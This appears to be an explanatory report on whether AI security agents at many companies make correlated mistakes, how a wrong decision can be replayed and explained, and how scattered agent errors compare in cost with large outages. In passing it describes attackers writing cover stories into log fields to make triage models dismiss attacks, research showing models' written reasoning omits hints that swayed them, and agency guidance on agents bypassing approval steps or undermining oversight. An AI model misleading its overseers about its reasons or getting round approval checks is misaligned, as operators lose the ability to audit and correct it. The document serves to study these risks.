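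## Do agents in separate organisations make separate mistakes?

When agents in separate organisations meet the same hard alert, many of them are likely to get it wrong. Running the agents on separate computers for separate customers doesn't make their errors independent. Engineers found the same problem in separately written programs in the 1980s, and their results apply quite directly to copies of an agent.

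### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions together and using the majority's output. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, two versions that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 will both fail on only 1 input in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

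The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

The students tended to go wrong on the same difficult points. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes.

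Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single problem and might not extend to others. Some advocates of multi-version software criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson rejected much of that criticism as inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of the students. Five agent systems produced 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. There were 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and each failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

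### Why independent runs can fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect this. For each input, they considered the share of all possible versions of a program that would fail on it. For copies of an agent, this corresponds to the difficulty of an alert. If an alert has difficulty *d*, two separate runs both get it wrong with probability *d*². Averaged over all alerts, this gives

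chance that both fail = average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between alerts. It is zero only if every alert is equally difficult, and only then do two copies fail independently. Otherwise, they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though neither copy influences the other.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of alerts wrong on average. That average can arise in very different ways:

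| Difficulty of the alerts | Chance that two copies both get an alert wrong | Chance that the second copy is wrong if the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every alert | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 50% for 2% of alerts, none for the rest | 1 in 200 | 50% |
| 100% for 1% of alerts, none for the rest | 1 in 100 | 100% |

When 2% of alerts have a difficulty of 50%, joint failure is 50 times as likely as when every alert has a difficulty of 1%. A test that runs each alert once and reports the average error rate can't distinguish between these agents. Running each alert several times distinguishes them by measuring the within-alert correlation, which is about 0.5 for the agent in the middle row.

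### The same alert at 1,000 companies

These chances of joint failure apply when both copies handle the same alert. If 1,000 companies each get a different, unrelated alert, about ten will get a wrong decision, whichever of the three agents in the table they use, and the errors will be scattered. It is reasonable to assume that errors on such alerts are independent.

But suppose a software company releases a new administration tool, and 1,000 companies with the same security agent install it in the same week. The tool runs commands on many machines at once, as some malware does, and no reputation database lists it yet. If the alert has a difficulty of 50%, about 500 agents will wrongly isolate a server, and chance will usually keep the total between 470 and 530. A faulty rule that matched the tool would have isolated a server at all 1,000 companies, so the agents do about half as much damage,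 but their errors happen just as close together.

Companies can meet the same alert for several other reasons:

- **A phishing campaign** can send nearly identical emails to thousands of companies.
- **A content update** can contain a flawed rule that raises the same false alarm at every customer, and each customer's agent then has to judge it.
- **A shared source of evidence**, such as a database of malicious addresses, can give every agent the same wrong information.

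A vendor can also change every copy of an agent at once by switching to a new model. If the new model misreads a common kind of log entry, all customers' agents become more likely, on the same day, to misjudge alerts containing such entries, much as a faulty rule update would reach all customers at once.

Attackers have a reason to look for shared errors, because a disguise that gets one company's agent to close an alert can be used against every other company with that agent. They may also be able to buy the product and rehearse on it. In simulated attacks, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* found that a triage model dismissed more attacks when cover stories were written into fields the attacker controlled. Wrongful closures may therefore be more correlated across companies than the difficulty of ordinary alerts would suggest.

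### What a vote can fix

A vendor could run the agent five times on each alert and use the majority verdict. If the alert has difficulty *d*, the majority is wrong with probability

10*d*³(1 − *d*)² + 5*d*⁴(1 − *d*) + *d*⁵

| Difficulty of the alert | Chance that the majority is wrong | Companies in error out of 1,000, with one run | With five runs and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86% | 100 | 9 |
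| 30% | 16% | 300 | 163 |
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 70% | 84% | 700 | 837 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 900 | 991 |

As with three runs, voting reduces noise but makes bias worse, and it has no effect on errors for the administration tool with a difficulty of 50%. It also makes the agent's errors more like a rule's, since almost all the companies now get a given alert right or almost all get it wrong. A vendor that looks only at the average error rate could easily miss this, because fewer errors on many easy alerts can outweigh more errors on a few hard ones.

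How much voting helps therefore depends on how much of the error is noise. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked 28 models to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions. Each model judged every item three times at a temperature of 0.7. For two runs of the same model, the estimated correlation between their underlying tendencies to make a mistake had a median of 1.00 and an average of 0.84, so a majority vote of three runs gained almost nothing.

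Those models gave a single verdict without using tools. An agent that searches logs can take different steps on each run, so more of its error may be random. Some of the add-on scanners described earlier changed their verdicts often enough that voting could help them considerably.

Voting can also combine different programs or models. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three among their 48 programs. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. A vote removes a failure that only one member of the group has, but not one that two of them share. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

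### Do different models have different hard questions?

If copies of one agent find the same alerts hard, using different models across companies reduces the shared risk less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

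Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that pattern continues and each organisation buys the best available agent, errors may become more correlated across organisations as agents improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which separate firms used models to rank the same applicants and each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms that each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the agreement is not necessarily all error, but the simulation shows that firms deciding separately can still reach the same decisions.

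Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail together. Suppose three models each get two of four alerts wrong, and every pair of models shares exactly one error. In one arrangement, all three models are wrong on the first alert, and a different model is wrong on each of the other three. In another, a different pair is wrong on each of the first three alerts, and no model is wrong on the fourth. The error rates and pairwise overlaps are identical, but all three models fail together on a quarter of the alerts in the first arrangement and never in the second.

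In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of competition maths questions. Statistical models fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. Neither voting among the language models nor choosing which one to trust could have got those questions right.

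The 5.2% comes from 17 of 330 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model, and a few such mistakes could noticeably change a count this small. However, all the models also failed together more often than predicted on programming tasks, where running the code shows whether an answer is right.

### A second model as a check

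A company might have a second model check its agent's verdicts. What matters then is how often both are wrong, which depends on their error rates as well as on the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this as

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates and *ρ* is the correlation. If both models are wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2% of alerts. Replacing the second model with one from another family might reduce the correlation to 0.26. But if the new model is wrong 15% of the time, both are wrong on 4.3% of alerts, so the company has gained nothing.

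The two correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models on true and false claims. The researchers read each model's verdicts from its internal activity instead of its written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

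Adding more models also has limits. Li and Hai found that the errors of open models from different families had a correlation of roughly 0.6. In their simplest mathematical model, if each member of a committee is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 14% of the time. If the errors were independent, the committee's error rate would fall to zero as it grew.

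It may be better to choose models by how differently they behave than by who made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much 38 models differed by how poorly their answers to ordinary chat prompts compressed together, after correcting for features such as length. Under a majority vote, groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the measure requires no labelled alerts.

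### From exam questions to security logs

The figures from these benchmarks don't carry over directly to security alerts. Kim and colleagues found that models share wrong answers, but this has little relevance to a verdict with only two options, such as harmless or malicious, because two agents that both misjudge the same alert must give the same wrong answer. The finding is more relevant to choices with many wrong options, such as which server to isolate. The benchmarks also gave every model exactly the same question, while agents at different companies see different logs and tickets.

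The reason for the correlation, that some cases are hard for almost every model, probably does carry over. For instance, the four models in Barnes's simulated attacks all tended to overreact. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed logs from Windows and Linux computers and asked them to find signs of an attack.

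Most of the false alarms, 350 in all, came from only one or two models each, while four or more models agreed on only 19. This is the best evidence in security that different models make separate errors. Anand and colleagues suggest combining models to reduce false alarms.

The errors were still far from independent. In one set of logs, the models had to find changes that would let an intruder keep access to a computer. Each model raised between 3 and 34 false alarms among 64,234 harmless log entries. If the errors had been independent, there would have been about a 4% chance of two or more models flagging the same harmless entry. But four harmless entries were each flagged by at least four models.

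The models' explanations suggest why. For 18 of the 19 widely shared false alarms, they relied heavily on suspicious-looking names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs" and a script called "login_keys_64bit.bat". Most log entries look harmless to every model, but a few look alarming to nearly all of them. A new administration tool with an unfortunate name could have the same effect at many companies at once. (Four of the 19 involved activity, such as disabling integrity checks, that different security teams might reasonably judge differently.)

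Anand and colleagues did not compare missed attacks in this way, because a model that misses an attack often writes nothing to compare. It is therefore less clear whether different models would wrongly close the same alerts.

### How much local differences help

The discussion so far has treated a shared alert as equally difficult for every copy of the agent. But one company may have a ticket explaining the new administration tool while another has none, and a third may have given its agent different instructions or stored past corrections in its memory. These differences can lead the agents to make mistakes on different alerts, and theory supports this. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions built by deliberately different methods. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that this forced diversity can, in theory, make joint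 failures even rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently.

This happens when one agent does well on the alerts that the other finds hard. Suppose each of two agents has a 50% chance of failing on 2% of alerts and never fails on the rest. If their hard alerts are the same, both fail on 1 alert in 200. If they have no hard alerts in common, they never fail together. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 alert in 10,000. To match that rate, they could share only one in fifty of their hard alerts. Local differences would have to be very effective to reduce the overlap that much.

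There is some evidence that differences in local data and log format change an agent's errors. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports that a triage model caught 30% of attacks with local identity data and 21% without it. Anand and colleagues gave models the same activity in two log formats, and only 1 of the 75 false alarms appeared with both. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since repeating the test with the same format might also have changed some of the false alarms.

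Differences in workflow can separate errors too, but the five workflows that Tsegai and colleagues compared still had 26 missed attack alerts in common.

For the administration tool, suppose (with invented numbers) that 600 of the 1,000 companies have a clear ticket, which reduces the difficulty to 5%. The other 400 have no ticket, so it stays at 90%. About 390 agents would be wrong, 30 at companies with a ticket and 360 at companies without one. The tickets prevent many errors, but most of the remaining ones occur at companies with the same gap in their records.

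Permissions can further reduce the number of wrongful actions. If only 300 of the companies let their agent isolate a server without approval, and those companies have tickets as often as the rest, about 117 servers would go offline immediately. At the other companies, a person could reject the agent's recommendation. But a company can't assume that its settings make it different from other customers. If most customers keep the vendor's default model, instructions and permissions, their agents may differ only in the data they read.

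## Can a wrong decision be reproduced and explained afterwards?

A company can usually reconstruct what an agent read and did if it saved the right records at the time. Making the agent repeat a mistake is harder, and the agent's written reasons may leave out what influenced it. Long before language models, engineers had ways of coping with some faults they couldn't reproduce on demand.

### Bugs that vanish on a second try

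In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Jim Gray (1985) distinguished two kinds of software bug. A Bohrbug, named after the solid Bohr atom, causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur. A Heisenbug, named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to vanish when someone retries the operation or studies the bug. The fault behind the July 2024 crash was a Bohrbug and easy to reproduce, since the same file crashed any machine with the affected sensor at the next named-pipe event.

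Gray conjectured that most bugs in well-tested software are Heisenbugs, because reviews and tests remove the ones that fail every time. The remaining bugs depend on rare coincidences, such as storage running out at the wrong moment. To check this, he examined error logs from several dozen systems, looking for faults in the spooler, the program that queues documents for printing. Whenever one of the spooler's processes detected a fault, it stopped and a second process retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one recurred on the retry.

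This is strong evidence about one program, but Gray also cites a less impressive result from an IBM operating system, whose recovery routines kept it running after 76% of the faults they handled.

A Heisenbug need not involve real randomness. The program would fail again with exactly the same timing and memory contents, but nobody can recreate those conditions. An agent's run-to-run variation is similarly hard to reproduce in practice, whether it comes from random sampling or from rounding that depends on what other requests the server is handling. An alert that the agent gets wrong in 3% of runs behaves like a Heisenbug, and one that it gets wrong in 95% of runs is close to a Bohrbug. However, release tests can remove an agent's near-Bohrbugs only if the test alerts resemble the ones that cause them.

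### When retrying works

Gray argued that software can be reliable despite unrepeatable bugs. If a fault vanishes on a retry, the system can often survive it by retrying. He guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code still contained several thousand bugs, but calculated that software stopped a given system only about once in 50 years.

Retrying worked because each process checked its own inputs and results and stopped as soon as it found an error. Tandem's systems also grouped changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. If a process stopped halfway through a bank transfer, for example, the system could undo the partial changes and let a backup process start again from the original request.

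An agent that wrongly isolates the file server doesn't stop or report an error, so nothing triggers a retry. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that agents can fail silently, and that an early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later. The effects are also hard to undo. An administrator can reconnect the server in a minute but can't restore the hours of work that staff lost while it was offline. If the agent wrongly closes an alert, an analyst can reopen it but can't take back data that the intruder has already copied.

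For actions like these, the retry has to come before the action. A company could run the agent several times and isolate the server only if most runs agree, although this helps with noise and not with bias. Gray described a similar limit for pairs of processors that execute the same instructions in lockstep. Each pair protects against hardware faults, but a software bug makes both processors fail in the same way. Retrying a deterministic agent with the same seed also repeats the mistake. A company that controls the seed can avoid this by using a different seed for each retry and recording all of them.

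According to a newsletter from TinyFish, security agencies from five countries, including CISA and the NSA in the US, told organisations in May 2026 to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency when they deploy agents.

### What to save from the night of the mistake

Suppose the agent isolated the file server at 2 a.m., and it turns out that the contractor was doing approved maintenance from a hotel, which explains the unfamiliar address. To replay the decision, the company needs the following:

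| What to save | Why it matters | Can a customer of a hosted model get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Another version may decide differently | Usually, by requesting a fixed version, but only until the host retires it |
| Full prompt, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and stored corrections | A small change in wording can change the decision | Yes, if the company runs the software that assembles the prompt |
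| Retrieved documents, such as the change ticket | Someone may edit or delete them | Yes, by saving a copy when the agent reads them |
| Tool results as they stood, with times | Log entries arrive late and reputation scores change | Yes, by saving each result when it comes back |
| Sampling settings and seed | They control the random draws | Settings, usually; a seed only from some hosts |
| Serving conditions, such as hardware and batch | They affect rounding | Generally not |

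The time of day also belongs on the list. The ticket allowed maintenance between 1 and 4 a.m., so an agent that investigates again at 9 a.m. may conclude that the work is no longer approved. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism*, a blog post on investigating such failures, recommends giving the agent a frozen clock. It also suggests saving the model's token probabilities for a sample of requests, because a shift in these may be the only sign that a host has changed the model.

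The best place to collect all this is the harness, the program around the model that assembles its prompts and carries out its tool calls. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends building the record there and keeping it where the agent can't rewrite it. The host's own copy may be gone if the company discovers a wrongful closure two months later. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and keeps nothing for customers with zero-retention terms.

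A company that buys a finished agent usually doesn't control the harness. It may get a written explanation and a list of the agent's steps, but only the vendor can save the full prompt. The company should find out what the vendor keeps, and for how long, before letting the agent act.

### Replaying, regenerating and rerunning

Replaying the record means going through the saved steps in order without calling the model again, so it works however random the agent is. The record, which Huo and colleagues call a trajectory, contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and the result for each step. A replay might show that the agent misspelled the server's name when it searched for tickets and got an empty result.

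Long records are hard to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents doing AI research that generated almost 13 million tokens. Language models can help people interpret such records, but they leave reviewers with many choices that could change the conclusion. The researchers' software therefore links each model-assigned label to the steps it came from, so that a reviewer can check it. The record of one alert investigation would be far shorter, but a SOC may have thousands of alerts a day.

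Regenerating the output means making the model produce the same text again. An auditor could use this to confirm that a saved record is genuine, or to change one line of the ticket and be sure that any difference in the decision came from that line. Regeneration requires the same seed and the same arithmetic, so customers of hosted models mostly can't do it.

Rerunning means starting the agent many times from the same point and counting how often it isolates the server. This doesn't require identical arithmetic, so it is the most useful of these methods for a customer of a hosted model. But it requires more data than a replay, because the agent may search the past week of logins when it originally searched only the past day, and the saved results don't cover that search. The company therefore needs a frozen copy of the logs and tickets. It also needs simulated response tools, or the reruns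 could take the real server offline again.

### Fifty reruns without a mistake

If the agent isolates the server in 3% of runs, there is a 22% chance (0.97^50) that it won't do so in any of 50 reruns. An investigator who sees 50 correct decisions therefore can't rule out the agent as the cause of the isolation.

| True rate of the wrongful action | Chance of not seeing it in 50 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
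|---|---|---|
| 30% | almost 0% | 9 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 3% | 22% | 99 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Even a much longer run of correct decisions wouldn't rule out a fault by either the vendor or the company that supplied the data. Huo and colleagues note that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a genuine defect, sampling, the environment or some combination of these. The wrong decision may fail to recur because the host has changed the model since the incident, or because the frozen data lacks an entry that the agent saw at 2 a.m.

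Failed reproductions may also be common. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of error on each of 1,000 alerts and a 90% chance on each of 10 harder ones. It will make about 30 errors on the first group and 9 on the second. About three-quarters of the errors an investigator sees would then usually disappear on a rerun, even though the agent has a serious bias on the ten hard alerts.

The rate helps the company choose a remedy. If the agent isolates the server in 45 of 50 reruns, the company should look for a recurring cause, such as an instruction to treat every unfamiliar address as hostile. If it does so in only two of the 50, a vote among several runs would probably have prevented the mistake.

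Reruns from later points can help locate the error. For example, the agent might isolate the server in 3% of runs that start from the alert, but in 70% of runs that start just after the failed ticket search. The failed search would then be the step to fix. A long investigation requires many reruns, since 50 from each of 20 steps add up to 1,000.

### Can the agent's explanation be trusted?

Suppose the agent reports that it isolated the server because of the login from an unfamiliar address. If the model wrote that explanation after acting, the explanation can't have influenced the action. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the action, but it may still omit something that mattered.

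Anthropic researchers tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers, such as a remark about which answer the user preferred. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest.

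Those models date from early 2025, and a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. An agent investigating an alert has to search for most of its evidence, and the record shows those searches regardless of what the agent writes about them. Its reasons may therefore be easier to check than a model's reasons for an exam answer. But the record doesn't show how much weight the agent gave each result, or whether a suspicious-looking file name affected its decision more than the login did.

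The link that Anand and colleagues found between shared false alarms and alarming names needs the same caution, because it is based on the models' own explanations. An agent can also be right about the attack, as the models in Barnes's simulations were, but fail to explain in its report why it also isolated an unrelated machine.

A better test is to change the supposed cause and rerun the agent. The company could remove only the unfamiliar login from the frozen data and compare the isolation rates. If the rate falls from 30% to 5%, the login mattered, and a few dozen runs on each version of the data are usually enough to detect a drop that large. If the rate stays at 30%, the stated reason is probably wrong or incomplete. Rarer errors require many more runs. Detecting a fall from 3% to 1% takes about 600 runs on each version, by the same formula as for comparing two versions of an agent.

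A company that can't explain a mistake may also overreact to it. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) says that existing incident-response frameworks don't adequately deal with "unobservable decision rationales". It warns that organisations may then fail to grasp the scope of an incident and suspend whole systems unnecessarily. For example, if an agent wrongly isolates one machine, a company might switch the agent off everywhere because it can't tell which other decisions had the same cause.

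### The October 2026 guidance

US agencies have begun to treat evidence about agents' behaviour as a normal part of incident response. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence" agents, which the agencies define broadly as systems that act on their own to pursue a goal. The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence.

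Several other practices would make that evidence more useful. The agencies advise organisations to give agents written instructions that state a task's scope and limits, so that an investigator has something to compare the agent's actions with. They recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which produces a record separate from the agent's own account. They also want organisations to monitor for unexpected activity, validate and secure the monitors, and decide in advance how to score an incident's severity.

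The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. In its press release, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices.

The wrongly isolated file server probably would not count as an incident under the guidance. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on its task, or the operator's means of oversight. An agent that bypasses an approval step to isolate a server would fit this definition, but one that has permission to isolate servers and picks the wrong one probably would not. A security team that saves full records only for control incidents could therefore lack the records needed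 to replay an ordinary mistake.

The definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting instructions in an email that the agent reads. To determine whether a wrongful action falls under the definition, investigators may need the exact text of every email, ticket and log entry the agent read before it acted.

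## When do many small errors cost more than one large outage?

An agent's small errors cost more than a large outage if they are frequent enough and continue for long enough. The comparison depends on the error rate, the number of decisions, the cost of each error, and the time until someone notices. With plausible values, either the errors or the outage can cost more.

### 8,000 machine-hours a day

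This example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A vendor has 10,000 customers, and its agent makes 200 decisions a day for each of them. In 0.1% of decisions, the agent takes a wrongful action that puts one machine out of use for four hours. The daily loss is

10,000 × 200 × 0.001 × 4 = 8,000 machine-hours

and each customer suffers about six wrongful actions a month.

Suppose the vendor ships a bad rule that stops 500,000 machines for four hours, a loss of 2 million machine-hours. The agent's errors add up to the same loss in 250 days. If the vendor ships such a rule once every three years, the outages average about 1,826 machine-hours a day, less than a quarter of the daily loss from the agent's errors.

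The two costs would be equal if the agent made a wrongful action in about 1 in 4,400 decisions instead of 1 in 1,000. Several other changes also reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Agent's errors (machine-hours a day) | Bad rules (machine-hours a day) | Larger cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 1,826 | Agent's errors |
| One error in five lasts a whole weekend (60 hours) | 30,400 | 1,826 | Agent's errors |
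| The error rate is 0.01% | 800 | 1,826 | Bad rules |
| Staff undo each wrongful action in 30 minutes | 1,000 | 1,826 | Bad rules |
| A bad rule ships every six months | 8,000 | 11,000 | Bad rules |
| The bad rule stops 8.5 million machines, as in July 2024 | 8,000 | 31,000 | Bad rules |

An hour of isolation counts the same in machine-hours for a laptop as for a shared file server, so it helps to repeat the comparison in money. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an estimate from Parametrix, an insurance services company, that the July 2024 outage would cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. The agent in the example takes 2.19 million wrongful actions in three years, and each would have to cost about $2,300 to match one such outage. Isolating a file server that fifty people use could easily cost that much, but isolating one laptop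 probably wouldn't.

The example also assumes far more decisions than at least one major vendor's agent has made. Google Cloud said in June 2026 that its triage agent had investigated over 5 million alerts, a total the agent in the example would reach in two and a half days. Even if every investigation had led to an action, with the same error rate and loss per error as in the example, the total loss would have been 20,000 machine-hours, a hundredth of the loss from the outage. Steady losses from agents' errors are therefore mostly a concern if agents are used more widely than this.

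The totals leave out the scattered wrong matches that rules make every day, which would add to the cost of rules. But a company that adopts an agent usually keeps its existing security software and still receives content updates, so it bears the agent's errors in addition to the risk of an outage.

### A queue for repairs

The example counts four hours for every stopped machine, whether one machine stops or half a million do. This probably understates the time lost in a large outage, because machines that fail together have to wait for the same repair staff.

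Suppose a company's technicians can repair *r* machines an hour, and *N* machines fail at once. The last machine waits *N*/*r* hours and the average machine waits about half as long, so the total loss is about *N*²/(2*r*) machine-hours. If the technicians repair ten machines an hour, 40 failed machines wait two hours on average and lose 80 machine-hours. With 400 failed machines, the average wait is 20 hours and the total loss is 8,000 machine-hours, a hundred times as much for ten times as many failures. An agent that wrongly isolates six machines a month rarely creates a queue.

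After the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024, staff had to repair each crashed computer by hand, and some organisations took far longer than others. Tully, Rao and colleagues used internet scans to measure how long US hospitals' online services were down (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). Of these services, 58.1% recovered within six hours, while 7.8% took more than 48 hours. The slowest 7.8% must have lost more time in total than the 58.1% that recovered within six hours, since 7.8% × 48 is more than 58.1% × 6.

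A large outage can use up spare capacity as well as staff. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike outage. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, told customers that a crew-tracking tool could not process the unprecedented number of changes. On the Monday after the outage, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, while United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200, according to Fortune (2024). Delta may have been unusually exposed, since Bastian said it relied more heavily on CrowdStrike and Microsoft than any other airline. Even so, a few failed computers probably would not have overloaded the crew-tracking tool.

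New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers manually and that Bastian put the cost at half a billion dollars over five days. That is $12,500 per server, though Bastian gave the figure while seeking compensation from CrowdStrike.

Organisations also become less able to help each other. A hospital without its imaging system can normally send urgent patients to a neighbouring hospital, but this is harder if the neighbour's systems are down too. Tully and colleagues used internet scans to detect disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they examined. The affected services included fetal monitoring and portals for transferring patients, but the scans can't show whether any patient was harmed.

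These effects can outweigh the agent's higher average loss, but the outage in the example would still have to be larger. To match three years of the agent's errors, it would have to cause a loss of 8.76 million machine-hours, which means stopping 2.19 million machines for four hours each. If the loss instead grows with the square of the number of machines, as in the repair queue, stopping about 1.05 million would be enough. That is about twice as many as in the example, instead of more than four times as many. Companies can shorten the queue by hiring extra technicians, but in a worldwide outage many other companies want the same people.

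A company may also reasonably prefer small, steady losses to a rare outage with the same average cost, because losing a week at once could bankrupt it, while losing a few hours every month is only a nuisance. *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, by Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, derives a condition under which any risk-averse company would prefer the losses it faces with varied software to those with uniform software. By the same reasoning, a company might accept an agent whose errors cost more on average, as long as those errors stay scattered.

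### Would anyone notice a doubling?

The longer it takes someone to notice an error, the longer a wrongly isolated machine stays offline and the longer a fault that raises the error rate goes uncorrected.

Suppose a change to the model doubles one customer's wrongful actions from an average of 6 a month to 12. Monthly counts vary by chance, so the customer investigates only if there are 11 or more. If the errors are independent, this threshold would cause a false alarm about once every two years at the original average. After the doubling, the customer would have about a 35% chance of missing the change in the first month. Investigating at 9 or more would reduce that chance to about 15%, but would cause a false alarm every six or seven months.

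The vendor could notice the doubling much sooner by pooling data from all 10,000 customers. It would normally see about 83 wrongful actions an hour, and about 167 after the doubling. An alarm set at 120 an hour would go off by chance only about once a year and would almost certainly catch the doubling within an hour. In practice the threshold would have to be somewhat higher, because errors cluster when many customers receive the same hard alert.

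This only works if someone labels each wrongful action as an error within the hour. The agent's own records list 83 isolated machines with a reason for each, and may show no sign of a mistake. If customers reported only 5% of the errors, the vendor would get about 100 reports a day before the doubling and 200 after it, and the increase would still be obvious within a day or so. But the vendor would also get 200 reports if the agent hadn't changed and customers had become twice as likely to complain.

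A doubling of errors can go undetected for a month and still do much less harm than the outage. The extra errors lead to 8,000 lost machine-hours a day, or 240,000 in a month, about an eighth of the outage's total. A tenfold increase would match the outage in 28 days, but each customer would have two wrongful actions a day and would reach 11 within a week. So when customers can see the errors, the most harmful changes are usually the easiest to notice. Faults that affect only some of the agent's decisions are harder to find, and so are errors that customers never see.

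### Three faults that looked like normal variation

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, shows how a shared cause can produce scattered symptoms:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. The fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic, on 29 August, made it much worse, and at the worst hour two days later it affected 16%.
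- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that a model might put Thai characters into an English answer.
- **A compiler bug.** A change to the code that selects tokens exposed an older bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

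Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed its first fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. Fixes for the three faults continued until at least 16 September.

Anthropic had used the usual safeguards, including benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations with the faults. If misrouting sent a user's request to the wrong server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

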